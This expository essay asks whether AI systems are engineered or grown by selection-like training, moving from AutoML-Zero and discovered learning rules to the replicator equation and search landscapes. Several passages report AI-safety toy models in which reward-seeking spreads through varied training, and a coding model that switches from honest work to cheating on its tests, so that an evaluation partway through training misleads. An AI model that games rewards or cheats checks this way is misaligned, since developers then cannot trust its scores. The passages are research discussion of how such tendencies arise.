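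In the main experiments, every program started empty. The search repeatedly took a small random sample of programs, copied the best one, usually made a random change to the copy, and deleted the oldest program in the population. A change could add or remove an instruction, alter one of its inputs or outputs, or replace a whole part with random instructions. Nothing steered these changes toward improvements, so the search relied on trying a very large number of programs. Each processor core got through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, partly because the test problems were small and a check avoided scoring equivalent programs twice. With 10,000 processes running for five days, that comes to roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs.

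Even on the trivial task of fitting a straight line, only about one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that task, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder, because it could build on partial successes.

One experiment rediscovered backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a neural network's gradient. This is the most famous result, but it also had the most human help. Real and colleagues generated the data with a neural network and allowed only the operations and program lengths that a known solution needed.

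The main experiments placed fewer constraints on evolution. The task was to distinguish two kinds of object in tiny photographs from a standard collection called CIFAR-10. The best evolved algorithm got 84.06% right, compared with 82.22% for a simple two-layer neural network and 77.65% for a linear method. Real and colleagues tuned the other two methods with as much computation as they had used to find and tune the evolved algorithm. Researchers already knew the evolved algorithm's most useful techniques, such as averaging the parameters over the course of training. The search space did not include some techniques that the best image classifiers of the time depended on.

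People still did a good deal of the design. They chose the three-part structure, the test problems and the score. They also had to study the winning code by hand to learn which of its numbers they could safely tune for new tasks.

Other researchers looked for reinforcement learning rules. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues used a machine to find an entire update rule, the part of the algorithm that determines how an agent changes after each experience. A reader of Byrnes's essay raised AutoML-Zero and a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that had arrived at a well-known learning rule. Byrnes replied that the 2021 search covered at most 2<sup>104</sup> possible rules, so choosing one took no more than 104 yes-or-no decisions. He added that people had made sure the known rules were among the options and had supplied the thousands of lines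 of code around them. He had also written that any exceptions had not led to state-of-the-art results. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* similarly reported in 2022 that searches with minimal built-in structure had not yet outperformed algorithms written by hand.

That changed with work by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) in *Nature*. A reinforcement learning agent normally improves by reducing a loss defined by equations that people wrote. The researchers replaced those equations with a second neural network, the "meta-network", which started out random, so its outputs were useless at first. Hundreds of agents played different games in parallel, all learning by the meta-network's rule. The outer algorithm then calculated how to change the meta-network so that the agents would learn better, and repeated the process. Unlike AutoML-Zero, it used gradients, so the variation was guided.

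The team discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games, and a second, Disco103, by adding two harder collections of environments. They report that the discovered rules beat or matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks. Disco57 also worked in both added collections, which weren't used to discover it, and the two rules successfully trained agents in three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules improved as the researchers used more environments, more varied ones and more experience. The process required so much computation that the team had to develop several techniques to make it practical.

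People still chose the games, defined the reward, decided that agents should learn by reducing a loss, and wrote the outer algorithm that trained the meta-network. But nobody specified what the agents should predict about their situation, or how they should learn from those predictions. The researchers had to examine the finished rule to find out, and saw that some of the predictions anticipated large rewards. An automated search therefore did a substantial share of the design work on a learning algorithm, and people did not initially understand the result.

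People are therefore no longer the only inventors of important learning algorithms. Google DeepMind has since found others for games with hidden information by using a language model to propose changes, according to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*.

Byrnes's explanation has held up better than his history. AutoML-Zero could test a program in less than a millisecond, and Oh, Kemaev and colleagues worked with agents playing games. Both searches succeeded with learners that took little compute to run, as he would expect. Neither shows that a search would be practical if each learner needed months of training. The evidence on whether good learning algorithms are simple is mixed. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* analysed a rule found by a machine and used the findings to derive a compact formula, which also performed very well. The 2025 rules are neural networks that no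 one has reduced to a formula.

### Large language models

Today's large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text, are a harder test of this view. People invented the transformer, the network layout most of them use, and wrote the code that trains it. Training by gradient descent produced everything else. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) calls the internal structure of modern AI systems incomprehensible, unlike that of nearly everything else engineers have built.

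That alone doesn't refute Byrnes. An adult's knowledge is also an impenetrable tangle of connections, so by his analogy the trained model should be hard to understand. He said explicitly that he expected people to be able to follow an AGI's learning algorithm, but not its thinking.

Byrnes's critics pointed to something that looks like a learning algorithm inside the trained model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could read a few examples of an unfamiliar task and then do it without any change to its parameters, an ability that no programmer had written. One critic suggested that Byrnes was in effect defining a learning algorithm as one that people understand, which would explain why all of his examples were designed by people.

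Byrnes replied that this kind of learning is too shallow. Training stores knowledge in the parameters, while a model reading a prompt can store what it learns only in its activations, the temporary values it computes along the way. He doubted that activations could support a long series of new ideas, each building on the ones before. If a descendant of GPT-3 did become an AGI, he expected the reason to be that someone had found a way to keep updating its parameters as it worked. That would break his third condition, since the outer algorithm would still be running. But he called this the weakest part of his argument. A critic thought an external memory that the model could read and write would be enough, and they agreed that this was their central disagreement.

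Byrnes returned to it in March 2026 in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. In the discussion that followed, he proposed a thought experiment in which an LLM is trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He asked whether it could answer difficult questions that the books don't cover and develop the subject further.

Byrnes predicts that an LLM could not learn linear algebra from textbooks placed in its input. An LLM writes one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece it passes all the text in front of it through a fixed number of layers. A reader has to understand matrices before eigenvectors, and Byrnes thinks linear algebra contains more of these successive steps than the model has layers. He thinks writing notes doesn't help, because the model has to interpret them from scratch each time. A human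 student can make progress over weeks with the same books because her brain changes as she reads.

His main opponent accepted that current models would fail the test, which nobody has run, but thought later ones might pass. Through reinforcement learning, a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, so that even its early layers could quickly use a new idea. The opponent also doubted that automating AI research would require inventing anything as large as linear algebra, since the necessary fields already exist and models have learned them in training.

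Progress since then has made the limitation look less serious in practice. Byrnes had cited mathematicians' impression that LLMs, despite their achievements, did not come up with useful new concepts. Six months later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This shows that AI systems can sustain a long chain of original reasoning, which is much of what Byrnes doubted they could do without learning as they went. It doesn't settle the question, because a proof can succeed without creating a new body of concepts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post from 2026, states that no leading model could yet learn by changing its parameters in use. If that was still true in September, OpenAI's agents solved the problem without this kind of learning.

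Researchers disagree about how much this missing ability matters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many see it as a major obstacle. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory and better use of long prompts will help a lot in 2026 and 2027. Leaving training switched on is not an easy fix because, as Erden explains, a network trained only on new material tends to overwrite what it knew, and repeatedly retraining it on the old material takes more computation the longer it learns.

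### Progress that waits for an insight

If people have to invent the right learning algorithm, the pace of progress depends on when someone has the necessary ideas. In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he distrusted forecasts based on computer speeds. He also noted that the pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions and been disappointed, even when their predictions were reasonable at the time.

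*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how suddenly advanced AI could arrive. The title refers to an old scenario in which a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a new kind of AI rather than from LLMs. He thinks that, once this new kind does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published the same year, estimated that crossing the same gap would take millions of person-years. Byrnes's estimate is low mainly because he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core. A commenter objected that a simple algorithm can still take a long time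 to find and get working.

Another objection is that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would already have found it because it would make so much money. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part is closer to where players usually hit the ball. They show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, though neither had attracted nearly as much effort as companies now put into AI.

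On this view, the steady progress of existing models is little help in predicting when someone will find a different algorithm, much as a five-wheel lock gives no sign of progress until every wheel is right. The evidence is consistent with the insight coming next year or never.

Even after the insight, progress might be slower than Byrnes's estimate in person-years suggests, because person-years measure labour and leave out time spent waiting for results. In 2021 he argued that automated search would be hopeless if each early AGI took months to learn about the world. Engineers testing their own improvements would face the same delay, unless they could learn most of what they needed from short runs or small models.

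## The view that training a model is already a form of selection

Even if people write every learning algorithm, they don't write the models those algorithms produce. For example, nanoGPT, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, has about 600 lines of code, not counting standard libraries. The model it trains has 124 million parameters, and nobody chose their values. On this view, people design a search that finds the model, much as evolution found the brain. How much one can conclude from this depends on how closely training resembles selection, which is partly a mathematical question.

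### Grown, not designed

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the historical case in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He saw the same pattern several times in seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helped at first, but a more general method that could use more computation later overtook it. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in general methods for making discoveries,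 mainly search and learning, rather than what people have already discovered.

The history of language models mostly fits this. According to Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the layout of the network has mattered little since GPT-2, and progress has come from training objectives, data and scale. He expects robotics to go the same way. But by his account, people also moved their design work from the model's knowledge to the material it learns from. Developers at first trained on whatever they could scrape from the web. Later they cleaned the text heavily, in one case reducing a 6.1-terabyte collection to 750 gigabytes, and began to build special courses of text and practice environments.

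Sutton himself does not think language models have taken his lesson far enough. He co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience rather than from people. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that language models are about a quarter of intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the point more starkly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the training procedure well, but they can't explain how the billions of numbers it produces make conversation possible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these engineers to biologists who can read every letter of a person's DNA without knowing how that person will think. They add that biologists know more about how DNA works than engineers know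 about these numbers.

The book also draws a stronger conclusion from evolution, that training a mind towards a goal need not produce a mind that wants that goal. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, partly by giving them a taste for sweetness. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is intensely sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only that selection had rewarded eating energy-rich food would probably not have predicted this.

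Nobody seriously disputes that people grow models in the first sense. The stronger conclusion needs more support, because it assumes that training shapes a model in something like the way natural selection shaped humans.

### The replicator equation inside a training run

Biologists often describe selection with the replicator equation. If a type *i* makes up a share *x<sub>i</sub>* of a population and has score *f<sub>i</sub>*, and the population's average score is *f̄*, then

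d*x<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *x<sub>i</sub>*(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *f̄*).

For a given share, a type grows in proportion to how far its score is above the average, and types that score below the average shrink. The types can be organisms, or the different things that a single model might do.

Suppose a model responds to a task in one of two ways, choosing behaviour A with probability *p* and behaviour B with probability 1 − *p*. The behaviours earn rewards *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, so the average reward is *r̄* = *p r*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*)*r*<sub>B</sub>. The model stores a number called a logit for each behaviour. The odds of A, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal *e<sup>d</sup>*, where *d* is A's logit minus B's, so only this difference affects what the model does.

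One simple kind of reinforcement learning moves each logit by its behaviour's advantage, meaning its reward minus the average. The rest is short:

1. The difference *d* grows at the rate (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r̄*) − (*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r̄*), which is *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>.
2. By the rules of calculus, *p* changes at *p*(1 − *p*) times the rate at which *d* changes, so d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>).
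3. Since *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r̄* = (1 − *p*)(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), this is the same as d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r̄*).

That is the replicator equation, with A's probability as its share of the population and its reward as its score.

The ordinary policy gradient, the textbook method, differs only in that it moves each logit by the behaviour's advantage multiplied by the behaviour's probability, as the AI safety group Geodesic shows in a 2026 post. The probability appears because the model learns about a behaviour only when it tries it. The difference *d* then grows at 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), and A's probability follows the replicator equation multiplied by 2*p*(1 − *p*). That multiplier is at most a half and is close to zero when either behaviour is rare.

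The table shows both methods when A gets a reward of 1, B gets 0 and the model starts by choosing A one time in ten. The step size is 0.69, so the odds of A double at each step when the logit updates depend only on advantage.

| Step | Probability of A, moving logits by advantage alone | Probability of A, ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 11% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% |
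| 3 | 47% | 14% |
| 4 | 64% | 17% |
| 5 | 78% | 19% |

Both methods favour the better behaviour, but the policy gradient spreads it much more slowly when it is rare. If A started at 1%, the policy gradient would at first spread it at about a fiftieth of the replicator rate.

The multiplier also changes which behaviour wins. If a second behaviour is exactly as good as A, the ratio between the two stays constant under the replicator equation. Geodesic proves that under the policy gradient, whichever is more common at the start keeps pulling ahead as long as a worse alternative remains. Real training also estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with the two good behaviours exactly balanced ended with different proportions of the two, depending on which one the model happened to try early. The results varied more when each step was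 large and used few attempts.

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) separates three claims about two models that researchers often blur: that they are the same thing under different names, that a theorem connects them, and that they merely look alike and differ under conditions one can state. The derivation above connects training to selection by a theorem, for a model with a separate logit for each behaviour and very small steps. The ordinary policy gradient departs from this result. A large language model departs further, because its behaviours share parameters, so rewarding one alters the others.

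The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, has a place for that last effect. In one line, with *z* for a trait, *w* for the number of descendants and a bar for an average, it is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The covariance measures selection, and the remainder measures how far descendants differ from their parents. In the two-behaviour model, the covariance between reward and choosing A is *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), the rate derived above, and the remainder is zero. In a neural network the remainder can be large. Because the equation is true by definition, it can organise measurements but can't predict anything without them.

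### From small mutations to gradient descent

Much of a language model's training is gradient descent on existing text, with no trying and scoring. The best argument that this is related to selection is a 2021 result by Stephen Whitelam and colleagues in *Nature Communications*.

Whitelam and colleagues studied a very simple form of evolution. A program copies a network and adds a small random number to every parameter. The copy replaces the original if its loss is lower. A copy with a higher loss may also replace the original, but the chance falls quickly as the loss rises. They proved that, as the mutations become very small, this process turns into gradient descent with random noise added. Averaging over many independent runs removes the noise. In simulations, they saw the same correspondence with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

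Roughly, this happens because each small mutation is a step in a random direction. The sideways parts of these steps are equally likely to go either way, so they cancel out over many mutations. Downhill steps survive more often than uphill ones, so the surviving steps drift in the steepest downhill direction, which is the one gradient descent takes. The theorem describes the average path and doesn't imply that the two methods are equally efficient. Blind mutation may need vastly more trials to make the same progress.

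Biologists have also borrowed ideas about learning to describe selection. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) treat selection as a learning algorithm and measure its "regret", roughly the fitness a lineage loses by not yet having information that a better-adapted lineage would have. They prove that regret limits how much information selection can gain, and they checked the limits against experiments with the bacterium *E. coli*. An influential model from 1961 did not fit such experiments. Borrowing in both directions suggests that the shared mathematics is more than a loose metaphor, but it leaves open what selection acts on inside a trained network.

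### Measuring what spreads during training

Two models can earn the same reward for different reasons, and AI safety researchers want to know which reasons training favours. *Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, uses a toy model to examine one case, reward-seeking, in which an AI model habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and then acts on that reasoning. A model can also earn reward without thinking about it. In the extreme case, it memorises a good action for every environment (each task or game it trains on).

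In the toy model, each attempt at a task is either reward-seeking or direct, and the share of each kind changes much as in the replicator equation. The outcome depends on three quantities. The skill gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of attempt do. If reward-seeking attempts succeed 60% of the time and direct ones 40%, the gap is 20 percentage points. Learnability is how fast each kind improves with practice. Transfer is how much training in one environment changes the model in others. Both the habit of thinking about reward and skill at exploiting it can transfer.

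In a single environment, reward-seeking and direct skill compete. Both can eventually reach perfect performance, after which reward no longer favours either. Reward-seeking wins if it starts with an advantage and direct skill is slow to catch up. It can also win from an equal start if it improves much faster.

Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking because it may transfer better than direct skill. A trick that works in one game may be useless in another, while working out what the grader rewards could help in all of them. Practice in each environment then strengthens reward-seeking everywhere. With enough environments, it can become dominant even if the model almost never does it at the start. In the simplest version of the toy model, plotting the number of environments needed against the starting probability on logarithmic axes gives a nearly straight line, so each tenfold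 cut in the starting probability multiplies the number needed by about the same factor. Simulations in which some environments resembled each other more than others gave similar results, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as direct skill.

The argument depends mostly on those two provisos, and both are assumptions. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly does nothing for reward-seeking attempts at it, which the post acknowledges is probably unrealistic. A commenter objected that learning a skill should use up resources, so learning reward-seeking as well would be wasteful if it merely relies on the direct skill in each environment. The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Given these objections, the toy model provides a better reason to expect general strategies from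 varied training than to expect reward-seeking in particular.

The post called for experiments that would measure these quantities in real language models. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains that the framework deals with trait rates, or how common given traits are in a model's behaviour, and quantifies the training pressures that raise or lower them. Until then, researchers had mostly argued about such pressures in words, which made rival explanations hard to compare. The team tested the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups and on models of different sizes.

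The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. If a developer spreads the same amount of training over a hundred environments instead of one, the tricks specific to each environment get about a hundredth of the practice, while a strategy that works everywhere still gets all of it. Developers vary training because they want general ability, but if the prediction is right, they can't assume they will want every general strategy that results.

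Selection also needs something to act on. In the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero however good it would have been. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that, similarly, reward in reinforcement learning can only strengthen or weaken behaviour and motivations that the model explores. Researchers disagree about whether such training ever creates new ways of reasoning or only makes existing ones more common. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied this in a small artificial setting where they could check every step a network wrote. They first trained the network on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The network solved problems held out of its training, so the reward had strengthened something more general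 than particular answers.

### Where training and evolution differ

Evolution works on a population, while training updates one model. In reinforcement learning, however, the model's possible behaviours can be treated as the population, because the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the ones that score above average more common. Selection also doesn't need many individuals, since Whitelam and colleagues compared just one network with one altered copy.

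Some researchers look for a population inside the network instead. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing models by their "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what an AI does and that gain or lose influence through selection. It is hard to tell where one pattern ends and the next begins. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started out thinking of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, as competing units of selection, but ended up treating the definition of a circuit as the main problem, because different definitions lead to very different predictions. The shares of observable behaviours can already be measured, but competition inside a network remains an analogy until someone settles on units that can be counted.

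A second difference is that gradient descent guides its variation, while evolution relies on random mutations. Each step of gradient descent uses far more information than a single animal's death provides. The 2021 theorem shows that blind mutation with selection would tend to move in the same direction, so this difference affects the speed of training more than where it ends up, at least while the mutations are small. Random changes can even be useful in practice once a model has had its initial training. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a method that randomly changes such a model's parameters, tests each altered copy and combines the predictions of the best. The method relies on variants that are good at particular tasks being common close to the trained model. Although gradients guide training, engineers who follow them still don't learn what the parameters are for.

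The most serious difference between evolution and training is that evolution shaped the brain's ability to learn and left the contents of each mind to be learned during life. Genes build a brain that can learn a language but don't contain the language itself, whereas training puts the language directly into the model. Byrnes's comparison of code to the genome and training to a lifetime's learning reflects this difference, and the AI researcher Quintin Pope has used it to argue against expecting sudden gains in capability.

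One reply is that training could resemble a lifetime's learning and still be a kind of selection, since Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that evolutionary dynamics can plausibly operate inside a living brain as it learns. Another is that nobody designs an adult's mind either, so the word "grown" fits models equally well whether training is compared to evolution or to a lifetime's learning.

Neither reply fully rescues the argument from sweeteners. Evolution could only favour some genes over others a generation later. It could not correct a person's tastes as they formed. Training corrects the model's own behaviour many times over, so it ought to have much tighter control. But that control extends only to behaviour that occurs in training, so the model could still surprise us in a different way.

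### Quick to train, hard to foresee

Geodesic illustrates the gap with a model that has three possible motivations. One usually fails the task. The other two succeed equally often in training but lead to opposite behaviour elsewhere. Because these two earn the same reward, the one that was more common before training comes to dominate. A developer watching the training scores would see the same curve whichever of the two dominated.

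In another of Geodesic's examples, a model can do a coding task honestly, which works 80% of the time, or cheat, which always works. If cheating is rare at the start, the model first learns to work honestly, then switches to cheating with further training. A test partway through would therefore be misleading. When Geodesic simulated training on small samples, some runs turned to cheating early, even from starting points that had looked safe. Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that real language models behave like this.

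Attempts to steer a model's motivations face the same difficulty. In "inoculation prompting", developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it counts as following instructions. They hope the reward will then strengthen obedience rather than reward-seeking. Puria (2026) warns in *Puria's Shortform* that the method might strengthen reward-seeking anyway and only tie it to certain features of the training environment. Researchers can't yet predict which will happen.

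A recent contest gives some idea of how far off they are. A research group trained models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured how the other tendencies changed. Before releasing the results, it invited outsiders to predict them. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports the scores as rank correlations. Guessing would score about zero, and the highest achievable score was 0.85. The winning outside entry scored 0.36, or 0.28 if its 672 blank predictions counted as forecasts of no change. On that stricter count, the best entry was a theory based on human psychology, which scored 0.30.

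These forecasts were clearly better than chance but missed most of what happened. They were about models' tendencies, not their abilities. A developer might predict a new model's test scores quite well but have little idea what tendencies it will have.

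## How much a single trial can teach

In some searches, each failure gives almost no information, often because of the problem rather than the searcher. People who think of selection as slow usually picture this kind of search. A small puzzle helps separate the effect of the problem from that of the searcher. A computer holds a secret string of 100 bits, each either 0 or 1. A searcher proposes strings and gets a score for each one, and each scored string counts as one trial.

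### One puzzle, several kinds of feedback

Suppose first that only a perfect match scores. There are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, possible strings, and each wrong guess rules out just one of them. Every method then needs about 10<sup>30</sup> guesses, whether a brilliant engineer or a random number generator makes them. At a billion guesses a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

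Now suppose that each correct bit adds a point. A program keeps one string, copies it, and flips each bit of the copy with a probability of one in a hundred. If the copy scores at least as well, it replaces the original. When *k* bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy corrects one of them and changes nothing else is

*k* × 1/100 × (99/100)<sup>99</sup> ≈ *k*/270.

A random starting string has about 50 wrong bits, so the first improvement takes about five trials. The last improvement takes about 270, because by then almost every change does harm. Potter (2026), in *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition*, describes the same slowdown in a simulated population, where a random mutation is more likely to make a creature worse once it is better than average.

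Adding up the waits for all 50 bits gives about 1,200 trials. The true average is nearer 1,100, because some copies correct two bits while spoiling one. A common rule of thumb, *e* × *n* × ln *n* for *n* bits, gives 1,250. As with Arthur's lock, feedback shortens the search, here by 27 orders of magnitude.

Understanding the puzzle saves much less. A searcher who knows that each bit counts separately can score any string, then flip the bits one at a time and keep each flip that raises the score. This takes at most 101 trials, about a tenth as many as blind mutation. Each score has 101 possible values and so provides at most 6.7 bits of information, which means no strategy is guaranteed to identify the string from fewer than 16 scores.

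A gradient avoids that floor by supplying much more information than a score. Suppose we replace each bit with a dial that can point anywhere from 0 to 1, and the score falls smoothly as any dial moves away from its correct setting. The gradient then gives the right direction for all 100 dials at once. John Schulman and colleagues' *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) calculates that running a neural network forwards takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and that computing the gradient takes two more of each. One gradient therefore takes about as much computation as two further trials, whether the model has a hundred parameters or a trillion.

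The landscape can also make a search far harder. Suppose the program has 95 bits right, and the last five interact, so that correcting some of them without the others lowers the score. The program can then improve only when a copy flips exactly those five bits, and the chance of that is (1/100)<sup>5</sup> × (99/100)<sup>95</sup>, or about one in 26 billion. A gradient doesn't help, because every small change lowers the score. Flipping an average of five bits per copy instead of one cuts the expected wait to about 420 million trials, while someone who knows which five bits belong together needs only one trial.

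| What the searcher gets | How the searcher chooses strings | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| A score only for a perfect match | Any method | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| A point for each correct bit | Random mutation and selection | 1,100 |
| A point for each correct bit | One flip at a time, knowing that the bits are independent | At most 101 |
| A smooth score with a gradient | Following the gradient | The cost of about 3 for each gradient |
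| A valley five bits wide | Random mutation, one flip per copy on average | 26 billion |
| A valley five bits wide | Random mutation, five flips per copy on average | 420 million |
| A valley five bits wide | Knowing which five bits to flip | 1 |

Random mutation needs about a thousand trials on one of these landscapes and 26 billion on another. In the top row, intelligence makes no difference. The speed of a search therefore depends on the landscape and the feedback, as well as on whether its changes are random.

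Even 26 billion trials would take only four to 22 minutes at the speed of *AutoML-Zero*, which got through 20 to 100 million programs a second.

Engineers can also adjust the size of the random changes when a search gets stuck, which evolution doesn't do reliably. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* reports that on landscapes with many peaks and valleys, mutation rates typically evolve to a low value that holds back long-term adaptation. Most mutations are harmful, so a low rate helps immediately, while any benefit from crossing a valley comes later.

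### Peaks that no search can reach

Biologists have started to measure real landscapes. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) studied three proteins that control genes in the bacterium *E. coli* by binding to short stretches of DNA. For each protein, they measured how strongly 30,000 DNA sequences regulated a gene that makes cells glow. All three landscapes had thousands of peaks. Most were low and the high ones were rare, yet a series of small improvements led to the high peaks more often than chance would predict. Searches that started from the same sequence could end on different high peaks. Real landscapes can therefore be very rugged and still let some searches reach high peaks, although it may be hard to predict which peak a population will climb.

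Theoretical results are less encouraging for long sequences. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) proved that on many landscapes, the time a population needs to find a target grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when broad slopes lead towards the target. On these landscapes, the wait doubles each time the sequence grows by a fixed number of letters.

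A search can take impossibly long even if it never meets a dead end. Suppose the score of a three-bit string rises along the path 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, and every other string scores nothing. A search that starts at 000 and flips one bit at a time needs four steps to reach 110, although the two strings differ in only two bits. The longest path of this kind roughly doubles in length with each extra bit. For 100 bits it has more than 10<sup>29</sup> steps, which is too many for a search to finish in practice, even though every step improves the score.

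In this small example, a lucky double mutation would provide a shortcut, but Artem Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that some landscapes have no dependable shortcuts. His *Genetics* paper, *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, separates easy landscapes, where a population can reach a local peak in a feasible time, from hard ones, where it can't. A time is feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of genes. On the hardest landscapes, a population can't reach a local peak in a feasible time whatever its size or pattern of mutation, provided that a widely believed but unproved conjecture in computer science is true.

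Bacteria in one long-running experiment behave as if they were on such a landscape. *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap* describes the biologist Richard Lenski's experiment with 12 initially identical populations of *E. coli*, which began in February 1988 and had run for more than 70,000 generations. The bacteria were still getting fitter after 50,000 generations in the same simple environment. Kaznatcheev's theory could explain this, but so could a distant peak that the bacteria had not yet reached.

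His limit applies to engineers too. If no efficient algorithm can find a peak on a hard landscape, a clever search program can't either. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* considers theories that people cope with intractable decisions because evolution gave them good shortcuts. For several of these theories, finding the right shortcuts is itself an intractable problem. An engineer can avoid the difficulty only by knowing something about the landscape beyond its scores, or by choosing a different problem. Often the engineer doesn't need to reach a peak. A machine could far exceed human ability without being the best possible design, and these theorists put no limit on how quickly a search can get that far.

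### Speed limits from biology

Biologists have also asked how fast selection can work in easy cases. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave the first answer in 1957, and Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* presents a short derivation. Suppose a fraction *p* of a population carries a gene variant that raises fitness by a small amount *s*.

1. In each generation, average fitness is about *s*(1 − *p*) below what it would be if everyone carried the variant.
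2. In the same generation, selection raises *p* by about *sp*(1 − *p*).
3. Dividing the first by the second, each small rise in *p* costs 1/*p* times its size in lost fitness.
4. Adding up these costs as *p* goes from its starting value *p*<sub>0</sub> to 1 gives a total of −ln *p*<sub>0</sub>.

The advantage *s* cancels out, so the total loss for a variant that starts in one individual in a million is 13.8, however useful the variant is. With an advantage of 1%, the variant takes about 2,800 generations to spread through nearly the whole population, and with 10% it takes about 290. A stronger advantage means a larger loss per generation but fewer generations. If nothing else limited growth, a population in which every individual had carried the variant from the start would end up a million times larger than this one.

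Haldane thought that for one variant to completely replace another, the total number of deaths due to selection, spread over many generations, would typically be about 30 times the population size. If a population can spare a tenth of its reproductive capacity each generation, it can complete one such substitution every 300 generations. The geneticist Motoo Kimura later found that mammalian DNA changes much faster than this, and concluded that most of these changes make no difference to fitness.

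Kimura noticed in 1961 that Haldane's cost is also a quantity of information. Learning that a one-in-a-million event has happened provides 20 bits, which is the same quantity as 13.8 in different units. On his account, a population gives up some potential growth for each bit it gains. Robert Worden generalised this into a speed limit. As McGee and colleagues summarise it, the information gained can't exceed the accumulated logarithm of the selection pressure. If only the better half of each generation breeds, the limit is one bit per generation, so learning the secret string would take at least 100 generations.

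In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning to conclude that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. The physicist David MacKay had reached a different result in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a population that relies on mutation alone gains about one useful gene per generation, while a population that reproduces sexually gains roughly the square root of the number of genes. That is about ten per generation with 100 genes and about a hundred with 10,000. MacKay counted good genes, whereas Worden measured how far a population has concentrated on favoured types, so their limits aren't directly comparable. But MacKay's model shows that one gene per generation is not a general limit on progress.

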